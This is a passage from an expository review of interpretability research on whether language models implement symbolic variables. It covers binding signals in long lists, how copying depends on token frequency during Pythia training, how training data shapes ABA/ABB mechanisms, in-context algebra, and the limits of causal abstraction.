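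The tags also aren't discrete symbols like the names of variables in a program. Mixtures of two tags often worked as new tags, but when tags were too similar, the model confused their pairs and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. Tags are easy to keep far apart when there are only two or three pairs, but they might end up too close together in a long list.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three signals that a model could use to find the answer to "What does Tim love?":

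- a positional signal, which encodes which group in the list the question is about
- a lexical signal, which encodes the name in the question, so the model can look for the item bound to "Tim"
- a reflexive signal, which is a pointer to the answer item itself

To separate them, the experimenters used pairs of prompts like these:

- **Receives the patch:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
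- **Supplies the patch:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The normal answer to the first prompt is "tea". The experimenters copied the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into the first. In the second prompt, the question is about Ann, who is in the second group and loves pie. A positional signal would give "jam", the item in the second group of the first prompt. A lexical signal would give "ale", Ann's item in the first prompt. A reflexive signal would give "pie".

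The model could also have answered "pie" because the patch contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the group changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The patch at the usual layer evidently contained a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

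With 20 groups, the positional signal dominated only for groups near the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's answers after patching. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal was still present but less precise.

In the middle of the list, models relied more on the other two signals, and the balance between them depended on where the answer stood within its group. In "Tim loves tea", attention can carry information forward from "Tim" to "tea", but not back. Models mainly used the lexical signal when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive signal when it was the first, as in "Who loves tea?". They used both when the answer was in the middle of a three-item group.

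Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that predicts the score of each group i. Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate:

- score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex (only if i = l) + w_ref (only if i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on group p. Its width σ depends on p and is largest for groups in the middle. If σ is 0.5, the group next to p gets e⁻², or about 14 per cent, of p's positional score. If σ is 3, it gets 95 per cent, so position barely helps to distinguish the two groups. Like σ, the weights for the lexical and reflexive signals vary with position.

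They fitted the formula to Gemma's answers after patching and tested it on combinations of p, l and r that they had held back. It scored between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's probabilities. A version with only an exact positional signal scored between 0.42 and 0.46, which was worse than giving all 20 groups the same probability. Earlier studies had found that a positional signal explained retrieval well when there were two or three groups, but these results show that the conclusion does not extend to longer lists.

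These results show which signal determines the answer after a patch. On ordinary questions, all three signals normally indicate the same group, so the results don't imply that a model fails on 80 per cent of questions about the middle of a list. Errors become more likely when the other signals weaken as well. When the experimenters inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became more blurred. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

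The binding identifiers may be the form the positional signal takes in short lists, since they number the pairs in order. Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the names hardly mattered, which is consistent with this idea because they moved the names only after the model had added the identifiers.

Bindings in language models therefore have important properties of variables. An experimenter can change one value without disturbing the others, reassign a value to another person, and reuse the tags in a different task. But the models' internal methods lack layout invariance, because they depend on the length of the list, the position of the group and the order of the words within it. A program with 20 variables reads the tenth as reliably as the first, and it doesn't need a separate method to find a name from its item.

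Token invariance remains largely untested for binding, because both studies used ordinary names and words. The lexical signal seems the most likely to depend on the tokens, since it has to match a specific name. If the vectors for two rare names were very similar, the model could retrieve the wrong person's item even with distinct tags. Repeating the patching experiment with rare names would show whether this happens and whether the positional signal compensates for it.

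## How model size, training time and training data affect the mechanisms

The weaknesses described so far might be temporary. A model may copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones because it is too small or was not trained for long enough. In that case, a larger or longer-trained model would come closer to running an independent symbolic algorithm. But if the weakness comes from the training data, a larger model trained on the same kind of text would probably still have it.

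### Copying at different points in training

Niu and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to see how the dependence on token frequency develops. They ran the copying test on every band of the vocabulary throughout training, for the six models with at least 410 million parameters. One training step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

The 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed close to zero up to step 512. At some of these early steps, it copied between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent of the prompts made of the most common tokens, and none of the others. By step 1,000 it had some real ability to copy, but it was much better with common tokens. This difference shrank between steps 2,000 and 4,000 but did not disappear.

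Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden, because a prompt counts as correct only once the right token becomes the most probable one. Niu and colleagues therefore also measured the log probability of the right token, which reflects smaller improvements. It also jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, after a period of decline. They conjecture that induction heads form in this phase, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that these heads appear in Pythia at around step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between the two steps, so it is hard to say how sudden the change was.

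It isn't surprising that copying starts with common tokens. A model has to see a token many times before it can reliably read it or output it, and the number of times differs enormously between tokens. These are rough counts for two hypothetical tokens:

| The token occurs once in | By step 1,000 | By step 20,000 | By the end (step 143,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 210,000 times | 4.2 million | 30 million |
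| 100 million tokens | 21 times | 420 | 3,000 |

At step 1,000, a model could have a complete rule for copying and still fail on the rarer token because it had seen that token only about 20 times. If this were the whole explanation, copying should depend less and less on token frequency as the counts rise.

Niu and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and token index at each checkpoint, combining the model sizes. Its strength was about 0.95 when copying first appeared, fell to about 0.7 by step 20,000, and stayed there for the remaining 123,000 steps.

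They also plotted the gap in accuracy between the first and last bands, and between the best and worst bands. Both gaps peaked at around step 1,000, then shrank to a stable level above zero, and they were similar in all six models. Chance inflates the gap between the best and worst bands. With 51 bands, 1,000 prompts per band and a true accuracy of 99 per cent in every band, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. The gap between the first and last bands doesn't have this problem, but it ignores the other 49 bands.

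### Whether a larger model would close the gap

Niu and colleagues conclude that the dependence on frequency is fundamental and "cannot be bridged by simply scaling up the model". Their evidence covers a roughly thirtyfold range of model sizes and a sevenfold increase in training after the correlation had settled. The conclusion is reasonable within that range, but extending it to all larger models is riskier because the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

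The Llama models in the same study have at most 8 billion parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 50 times as much text as Pythia. The Llama models' accuracy still falls as the token index rises, so even that much more training data doesn't guarantee token invariance. But the correlations don't show how large the fall is, and it could be much smaller than Pythia's.

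Under-trained tokens could also explain why the gap doesn't depend on model size. If a string hardly ever occurs in the training text, a model with 12 billion parameters gets no more training on it than one with 410 million, and more steps on similar text wouldn't help much. If all six models fail on the same few targets, the stable gap is weak evidence about in-context learning.

Dependence on layout differs by task. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest of the six Pythia models and of the Llama models. Each word-index list has four words.

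| Task | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with 10 inserted tokens | 45.2 | 70.7 | 88.7 | 93.7 |
| Word index, second word | 12.8 | 22.4 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 65.7 | 66.9 | 57.4 | 71.8 |

Models can clearly get better at copying across a gap, but size isn't the main reason. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model by 18 percentage points. Within the Pythia family, the 2.8-billion model (76.1 per cent) did better than both larger ones. Llama's much longer training may explain its lead, although the two families also differ in their data and design. Distractors, however, hurt the largest Pythia model about as much as the smallest.

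Niu and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't remove these differences, because accuracy on easy and hard versions of a task rises and falls at the same checkpoints. They confirmed this pattern with a test for cointegration, a statistical relationship in which two quantities wander over time but stay close to a fixed relation. The test shows that the versions develop together, but they all run on the same weights at a given checkpoint, so a change that makes the model worse in general will lower accuracy on all of them at once. Accuracy could move together for that reason even if the gap between versions narrowed in a model trained on more text. The Llama results on copying with gaps suggest that more training text can narrow the gap.

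### Translation and swapped capitals

Copying appears early and quickly, but other kinds of in-context learning take much longer. Niu and colleagues tested translation with prompts such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->", using 200 common nouns. Translation accuracy didn't show the rapid rise between steps 512 and 1,000. It grew gradually, kept growing late in training, and was higher in larger models. This fits the evidence that translation depends little on the heads that copy single tokens. Translation also requires vocabulary in two languages, which a model can acquire only word by word.

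According to the group, a scaling law describes the improvement with model size, which would make the ability predictable. The formula in the preprint, with N for the number of parameters, is:

- performance ~ −2.77 × 10⁻⁷ × N^0.6675

This formula can't be right as printed. The minus sign makes performance negative, and more negative as models grow. Dropping the sign doesn't fix it, because the formula then gives an accuracy of 16 per cent for 410 million parameters and 148 per cent for 12 billion. The plotted accuracies may well follow a smooth curve, but this formula doesn't describe it. Fitting a curve to existing models is also a weaker result than predicting the score of an untested model.

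In the last task, the model has to override what it learned about Germany's capital. In the prompt's hypothetical, Canada and Germany swap capitals. The prompt gives Berlin as Canada's new capital, and the model must name Germany's. The correct answer, "Ottawa", isn't in the prompt. The accuracy curve for this task fluctuated heavily during training, even after Niu and colleagues smoothed it.

They regard success here as strong generalization because the model has to retrieve Canada's real capital and assign it to another country. But the prompt mentions two countries and one of their capitals, so a model could also succeed by a cruder method, supplying the missing capital. A prompt that rotates three capitals among their countries would separate the two methods better if it left two capitals unnamed.

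### Directions that carry the answer

The abilities develop at very different rates, so Niu and colleagues looked for something inside the model that develops the same way for all of them. They examined the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores.

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts. Each part has a direction vᵢ in the residual stream, a strength sᵢ, and a number uᵢ(t) for every token t. When the residual stream x points along vᵢ, that part raises the scores of tokens with a positive number and lowers those with a negative one:

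- score of token t = Σᵢ sᵢ × uᵢ(t) × (vᵢ · x)

The unembedding of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model has 5,120 such directions. The group ran 1,000 prompts per task at each checkpoint and measured how well each direction alone supported the right answer. They tracked the best direction's score and the number of directions scoring above 0.2.

The score of the best direction peaked around training step 1,000 and then declined. The number of strong directions peaked around step 20,000, then fell slowly without reaching zero. Each curve had a similar shape across copying, translation and the other tasks. Niu and colleagues point out that the first peak comes when the difference between common and rare tokens is largest, and the second when the correlation with token index settles. They hypothesize that the model's use of these directions is connected to how well it generalizes.

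As with the scaling law, the preprint's formula has a problem. It gives the answer token's score as vᵢ · x alone, which is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose vᵢ · x is 0.5, sᵢ is 2, and uᵢ is 0.3 for "node" and −0.3 for "yes". This direction raises the score of "node" by 0.3 (0.5 × 2 × 0.3) and lowers that of "yes" by the same amount, but the printed formula gives 0.5 for both. The formula measures how strongly the residual stream points in a direction, not whether that direction favours the answer.

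The signs of vᵢ and uᵢ cause another problem. Reversing both gives an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix and leaves the token scores unchanged, but vᵢ · x goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the direction no longer counts as strong. The group's code may include the missing factors, which would solve both problems. If it doesn't, the number of strong directions partly depends on which sign the software happens to choose.

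Even with the full formula, this analysis can't show whether a model processes symbols, because it covers only the last step, where the answer becomes a set of token scores. A lookup table and a rule over variables would both have to write their answer into the residual stream, and either could use few directions or many. The evidence is also limited to changes that happen at the same time in one model's training. So much changes in Pythia around step 1,000 that many unrelated measurements would peak there.

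The best direction peaked at about the same time for copying and translation, even though at step 1,000 the model was learning to copy but had made little progress on translation. The measure may therefore reflect a general change, such as a change in the overall size of the residual stream. To test this, researchers could score a wrong token in the same way and see whether the curves still rise and fall. Removing the strong directions would then show whether the model needs them.

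### From one method to another

Training can also change which method a model uses. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Four algorithms together explain the models' behaviour. A model can retrieve the training chain that the prompt most resembles or infer the chain from the prompt, and in each case it can use counts of single symbols or of pairs. Changing only the amount of training or the length of the context could switch the model from one algorithm to another, sometimes abruptly.

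More training doesn't always favour in-context learning. Singh and colleagues (2023), cited by Niu and colleagues, found that in small transformers trained on artificial data, in-context learning appeared and then faded with further training. So a single checkpoint, or even a rising accuracy curve, doesn't reliably show which method a model will end up using.

Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning emerges when the training data are bursty and include many rare classes. A bursty item occurs several times close together and then not for a long while, like the name of a minor character in a novel. A model trained on such data presumably learns to use the context because it sees each rare item too seldom to store much about it. But the finding doesn't show whether in-context learning relies on variables.

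### Varying the data for ABA and ABB

Li and Webb tested these variables directly by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Their standard network used the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2 model. Each prompt contained one example of a pattern followed by two more tokens, and the network had to supply the next token. For "fig moon fig tin oak", the correct answer was "tin". Every prompt used newly drawn tokens.

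Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of ABA prompts on which editing the residual stream made the network give the ABB answer ("oak"). To make the edit, they first averaged the residual stream at the example's third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. On each new ABA prompt, they then subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. In most experiments, they measured the flip rate when the network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

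The flip rate rose from near 0 per cent with 200 training prompts to 100 per cent with 100,000 or more. But the networks trained on very few prompts had memorized them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rate shows only that a network that hasn't learned the rule has no working variables for it.

A better test compares networks that all do well on new prompts. Li and Webb did this by restricting some tokens to a single role during training. With no restrictions, the flip rate was 98 per cent. When half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, the flip rate fell to nearly 0, but accuracy on new prompts like those in training stayed near the maximum. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore use very different methods, depending on their training data.

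Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed this test, while networks with larger vocabularies passed it. However, a network could pass without checking whether any two tokens are identical. Suppose "tin" and "fig" were always A in training and "oak" and "moon" always B. In the reversed prompt "oak tin oak moon fig", the answer is "moon". The network could get this right by choosing whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third. Prompts that fill both roles from one group would expose this shortcut.

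### Why a larger vocabulary helps

Vocabulary size had a sharp effect even when every token could fill either role. The number of possible examples may explain this. V tokens allow V × (V − 1) choices of A and B, and the two rules double that to roughly 2V × (V − 1) examples, while each network trained on 2 million prompts.

| Vocabulary | Possible examples | Training prompts per example | Flip rate |
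|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4,900 | about 400 | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 19,800 | about 100 | 5% |
| 500 tokens | 499,000 | about 4 | close to 100% |

With 50 tokens, a network could store a table of which rule each of the 4,900 examples follows. This table would work on new prompts because the network has already seen their examples. With 500 tokens, storing a rule takes much less capacity than storing such a table. Li and Webb attribute the early solution to first-order statistics (associations of individual tokens). But individual tokens carried no information about the rule in this experiment, so stored examples seem a more likely explanation.

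Adding rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5 per cent for two rules and 95 per cent for ten. But the ten rules were also longer, with five tokens each, and three of them used a third variable. The number of possible examples therefore rose from about 20,000 to about 3 million. The result doesn't show whether the variety of rules or the number of different examples raised the flip rate.

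With the smallest vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the network had become accurate. This resembles grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later switches to a general solution. For vocabularies of 50 tokens, Li and Webb compared the standard network, which has 86 million parameters, with a 2-layer network that has half a million. The larger network became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate was 0 per cent at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. The smaller network had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it became accurate. A larger network can thus take longer to start using variables because it has room for a solution that doesn't use them.

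This gives a different reason to doubt that scale would make language models token-invariant. Niu and colleagues treat the dependence on token statistics as a basic feature of in-context learning. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that it may instead come from the training text, since changing the data changed the mechanism while the architecture and task stayed the same. Ordinary text only partly favors a token-invariant mechanism, because names and nouns turn up in many roles but a fragment like "safeguar" has almost always had the same continuation. On this view, more varied data could reduce the dependence on token statistics where a larger model doesn't.

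The link to copying is still indirect because Li and Webb sampled all tokens equally often. Training the same networks with some tokens a thousand times more common than others would test whether unequal frequencies alone produce the slope that Niu and colleagues found.

### A network without attention

Attention seems well suited to symbols, so Li and Webb tested whether variables depend on it by changing the architecture, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They measured these flip rates at the end of training:

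| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate perceptron weights for each position | 100% |
| Queries, keys and values from one shared matrix | 100% |
| A small network in place of the query–key product | about 90% |
| Multilayer perceptron without attention | 100% |

The perceptron receives all the token vectors at once, joined into one long list of numbers. It took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its maximum accuracy, but fixed roles and small vocabularies affected both models in much the same way. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

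This conclusion is fair if a symbolic mechanism means an internal state that stands for the rule, works with any token, and changes the answer when someone replaces it. The old argument that ordinary neural networks can't have anything like a variable looks weaker as a result. But the flip rate is too weak a measure to show that a network runs an independent symbolic algorithm.

With two rules and a fixed layout, the network needs only one switch that selects the fourth token or the fifth. An intervention that reverses the switch will flip nearly every answer, regardless of how the network set it. The intervention is also less precise in the perceptron than in the transformer, where Li and Webb changed the state only at the third token. The perceptron has no separate state for each position, so they changed the whole hidden vector at every layer, including the part that produces the answer.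 They could have reversed the choice of answer rather than the rule inferred from the example.

The flip rate also doesn't test layout invariance. The perceptron has separate input weights for each position, so what it learns about the third token doesn't automatically apply to the fourth. Inserting one extra word into "fig moon fig tin oak" might ruin its performance, even if its flip rate is 100 per cent. A transformer shares its weights across positions, so it is more likely to handle the extra word, though it would also need training that rewards layout invariance.

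The flip rate can also be low when a transformer follows the rule. The transformer might compare the three example tokens only at the end of the prompt, in which case its state at the third token would contain no variable to swap. So the flip rate, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether the network uses a general algorithm.

To look for a richer mechanism in the transformer, Li and Webb trained simple classifiers on its state at the final token. A classifier trained on ABA prompts learned to recognize when the first of the two remaining tokens was the answer. On ABB prompts, the classifiers for layers 0 to 4 always tracked the token's role, A or B, while those for layers 7 to 11 always tracked whether it was the correct answer. The transformer therefore represents roles before it applies the rule to them, so its mechanism is more than a simple switch. Li and Webb say they don't know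 how the perceptron does the task.

A similar pattern appeared in a binding task with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the internal tags changed the answer on all prompts when tokens could be either names or attributes, but on only 44 per cent when each token always had the same function. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the rate was 23 per cent. A perceptron reached 100 per cent on this task too.

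### Algebra with tokens that have no fixed meaning

The ABA and ABB patterns are so simple that it is hard to tell whether a model is using a variable or a switch. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a harder problem, in which the meaning of every token changes from one prompt to the next.

The prompts consist of facts about groups. A group is a set of items with an operation that combines any two of them into an item of the same set, according to a few fixed laws. For example, hours can be added on a clock with four hours, numbered 0 to 3, so that 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 2 = 1. If the letters k, d, p and m stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 1 + 2 = 3 is written "dp=m". In the next prompt, d might stand for 3 or for an item in a different group.

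The vocabulary has only 16 such letters, far fewer than the 50 tokens with which Li and Webb's networks at first used no variables. But there are more than 500 million ways to assign letters from this set to a group of eight items, so memorizing what the letters mean is useless. The two studies together suggest that the number of tokens matters less than whether a token's identity helps predict the answer.

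The main model had four layers and trained on prompts with 200 facts. It was almost always right even when neither the fact it had to complete nor its reverse ("pd=m" for "dp=m") was in the prompt. It was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups it hadn't seen in training. As expected, its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which have an operation but need not obey any further laws, so the known facts don't determine the missing one.

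Todd and colleagues constructed prompts that a particular method could solve and tested the model on each kind. Using the four-hour clock, the methods work like this:

- **Copying:** the prompt contains "dp=m", so the answer to "dp=" is m.
- **Reversed copying:** the prompt contains "pd=m", and in many groups the order doesn't matter.
- **Identity:** "dk=d" shows that k changes nothing, so the answer to "kp=" is p.
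- **Cancellation:** "dd=p", "dk=d" and "dm=k" use up p, d and k as results of combining something with d. Each result can occur only once, so the answer to "dp=" is m.
- **Association:** "dd=p", "dp=m" and "dm=k" give the answer to "pp=", because pp = (dd)p = d(dp) = dm = k.

With 50 facts in the prompt, the model scored 97 to 100 per cent on the first four kinds and 60.2 per cent on association. With 100 facts, its association score fell to 56.5 per cent.

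Interventions showed how the model carried out some of these methods. A single attention head did most of the copying. Patching its output into a prompt without the required fact raised the probability of the right token by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. For the identity method, one head raised the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowered the score of the letter that changes nothing. If k is that letter in "kp=", the first head would promote k and p, and the copying head would suppress k.

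Cancellation worked like subtracting one set from another. Todd and colleagues found that one part of the model's final attention output represented the letters in the same group, and another part the letters already ruled out. When they combined the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, the model gave the answer expected from the new combination 99.8 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence for symbolic processing than a flip between two answers, because the experimenters predicted a specific letter out of several.

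The model still relied on a shortcut. In some groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, the order of the items matters, so reversing a fact can give the wrong answer. The copying head attended to reversed facts anyway and raised the score of whatever letter it found there. When the experimenters inserted a false fact, the head promoted the false answer along with the true one, so other parts of the model evidently have to correct the head's output.

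The model was worst at association, the method that most resembles ordinary algebra because it uses the result of one step as the input to the next. Some of its correct answers on prompts meant to test association may have come from partial elimination instead. The model learned abstract methods from training text without fixed meanings, but it did not learn one general procedure that applied all the laws equally well.

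The methods also appeared in a consistent order during training. The model first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong to the same group. It learned copying next, with a sharp drop in the loss, and reversed copying soon after. Identity and cancellation improved together more gradually, perhaps because both involve suppressing wrong answers. The model learned association last, and only partially.

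## Whether inexact behaviour rules out a symbolic algorithm

The network trained on algebra was almost perfect at some methods and unreliable at another, and language models copy common tokens better than rare ones. It is tempting to conclude from this unevenness that the models aren't running a symbolic algorithm. For language models, the argument goes like this:

1. An independent symbolic algorithm performs equally well whatever tokens fill its variables.
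2. Language models don't perform equally well on all tokens.
3. Therefore, language models don't run an independent symbolic algorithm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and Premise 1 is true by definition. But Premise 1 is about the algorithm, while experiments measure the whole model, which also has to read the prompt and output an answer. The argument therefore also has to assume that the rest of the model handles all tokens equally well.

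The evidence for premise 2 is good for copying, although a few under-trained tokens might produce much of the effect. It is weaker for in-context learning in general. Niu and colleagues describe the dependence on token statistics as probably inherent to in-context learning, but they varied token frequency in only one task. GPT-4 solved matrix puzzles about as well with arbitrary symbols as with digits. So the argument may succeed for one task and fail for another, even in the same model.

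At most, the argument refutes the strongest of the three claims about symbols in language models. The weakest claim, that models generalize beyond stored text, is already well supported, since models can copy random sequences that were almost certainly not in their training data. People may wrongly give up the middle claim, that models use variable-like representations, when they learn that copying gets worse for rare tokens. Three objections to the argument mostly defend this middle claim.

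### A correct rule with unreliable input and output

A model could apply a rule perfectly but misread some tokens or fail to output them. Suppose the rule itself never fails, and the other two steps succeed with these probabilities:

| | Reads the prompt correctly | Applies the rule | Outputs the right token | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 99.8% |
| Rare tokens | 0.98 | 1 | 0.97 | 95.1% |

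The model's accuracy falls by almost five percentage points, although the rule works equally well in both rows. This objection therefore defends the claim about variables, but not the strongest claim about the model as a whole, which still does worse on rare tokens. It could also defend the narrower claim that some part of the model runs an independent algorithm.

Anyone defending this narrower claim has to show that the errors arise outside the rule. Otherwise they could use the objection to excuse any failure, including that of a lookup table with missing entries. Nobody has yet found where the errors in the copying experiment arise.

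### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish what a person knows (competence) from what they do on a given occasion (performance). Griffiths and colleagues apply this distinction to sentences with several nested clauses, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". English grammar allows these sentences, but people have trouble understanding them. Some researchers attribute the difficulty to limited memory rather than limited knowledge of grammar, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures of neural networks may have a similar explanation.

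If the explanation is right, removing the limit should improve performance. Someone who knows long multiplication but makes mistakes doing it in their head should do better with pencil and paper. There is comparable evidence for the ABA rule. Gemma 2 rarely followed it after one example, but usually did when Wessel patched in activations from a prompt with ten examples.

The objection is weaker for copying. All the prompts were equally long, so a shortage of memory would affect common and rare tokens alike. A performance limit could explain the slope only if it depended on the tokens themselves, as a limit on reading or outputting them might.

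People's reasoning also depends on content, so it would be unfair to deny that a model has variables because it makes errors that people make too. But this comparison doesn't establish that either people or models use a symbolic algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, citing studies in which people used heuristics that depart from symbolic rules, and in which neural networks trained on many small learning problems matched the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models did. Given the distinction between competence and performance, errors alone don't refute the claim that a model has variables, but the distinction isn't evidence for that claim either. It also can't defend the strongest claim against those errors, because that claim is about performance.

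### Approximate rules

Attention in a transformer always gives some weight to the wrong positions, but the model's answers can still be exact. If a model assigns 70 per cent probability to the right token and spreads the rest over thousands of others, it will still be right whenever it outputs the most probable token.

Approximation is compatible in principle with even the strongest claim, unless the errors are large enough to change the answer and do so more often for some tokens than for others. This seems to happen with copying, although the published correlations don't show how often. A restricted version of the strongest claim might still be true, for instance that copying is token-invariant for all tokens that occurred often enough in training, but nobody has tested this properly.

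The claim about variables is easier to reconcile with inexact behaviour. A variable can carry slight traces of the token that fills it and still determine the answer, as the variables found by Yang and colleagues seem to do. But "approximately symbolic" means little unless someone states in advance how large the errors may be and where they may occur, because a table of memorized answers also approximates a rule for the tokens it covers.

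### From a circuit to an algorithm

Researchers often try to avoid these problems by looking inside the model for a circuit, a part of the network that carries a behaviour from input to output. But a circuit consists of weights and activations, which someone still has to interpret as an algorithm, and there is more than one way to do that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions studies from the 1990s in which researchers sorted the internal states of recurrent networks into a limited number of categories. They could then describe each network without variables, as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input.

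Causal abstraction is an attempt to define precisely when an algorithm describes a network. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network must always produce the same answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, explain this with a task from Geiger and colleagues, who developed much of the method. The input has four items. The network has to say whether the first two items and the last two are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. (The items were vectors of four numbers, but words are easier to follow.) One possible algorithm has two variables:

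- L: are the first and second items the same?
- R: are the third and fourth items the same?
- Answer "yes" if L and R have the same value, and "no" otherwise.

For "fig fig lamp crow", L is yes and R is no, so the answer is "no". For "tin oak moon moon", L is no and R is yes, so the answer is also "no". If we copy the value of L from the second input into the first, L and R are both no, and the algorithm answers "yes", which neither input produces by itself.

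An experimenter tests the network by copying the activations that supposedly represent L from the run on the second input into the run on the first. If the network also switches to "yes", its answer matches the algorithm's for that swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two answers match.

A different swap can distinguish this algorithm from one that stores only the first item. In this swap, the second input is "tin tin moon crow". L is yes for both this input and the first, "fig fig lamp crow", so copying L should change nothing. If the activations store the first item instead, the copy turns the first input into "tin fig lamp crow", and the answer should become "yes".

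The activations that represent L may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a learned map, which re-describes the network's hidden state in new coordinates:

1. Apply the map to the hidden states from both runs.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to L in the first run with those from the second.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the map until the network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts.

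Step 4 is risky because the experimenter trains the map to make the algorithm fit. The original method limits this risk by allowing only simple linear maps, essentially rotations.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and there is evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be nonlinear, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible answer. Transformers probably come close to satisfying both assumptions.

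Roughly, the result holds because each hidden state then identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated map can compute from the state what the algorithm would do and supply a new state that makes the network give that answer. The map is then performing the computation that the experimenter wants to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. On the equality task, more flexible maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, while linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The linear result alone might suggest that the variables exist only in certain layers. The more flexible maps also achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on swaps in an untrained network with random weights.

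The researchers then tested Pythia on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable for the order in which the names appeared. A flexible map fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Untrained models can't do the task, so the algorithm can't explain their behaviour, despite the close fit.

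Allowing any map makes the result meaningless, but restricting the maps requires an assumption about how the network represents information. Linear maps tracked what the 410-million-parameter model had learned much more closely, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find the linear assumption intuitively attractive here but say they can't justify it formally.

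In one of their experiments, they trained the flexible map on one set of names and it failed on others. This suggests a safeguard. An explanation in terms of variables should work for any names, so it should be tested on names that weren't used to find it. This is the token invariance test applied to the explanation instead of the model.

Much of the evidence for variables in language models does well by this standard. Yang and colleagues and Feng and Steinhardt both changed activations directly, without training a map to give the desired answer. Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell A from B, and it worked on new tokens. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is about unrestricted maps, so it doesn't undermine these results. But it does mean that a high score from a flexible map, with no test on new tokens, would be very weak evidence for a symbolic algorithm.

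### Many explanations of one network

Even with stricter methods, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a computer to go through all its possible circuits.

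There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. Two of them are:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Starting from the network, the group found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways on average. Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

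The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but training it on more than four made no further significant difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

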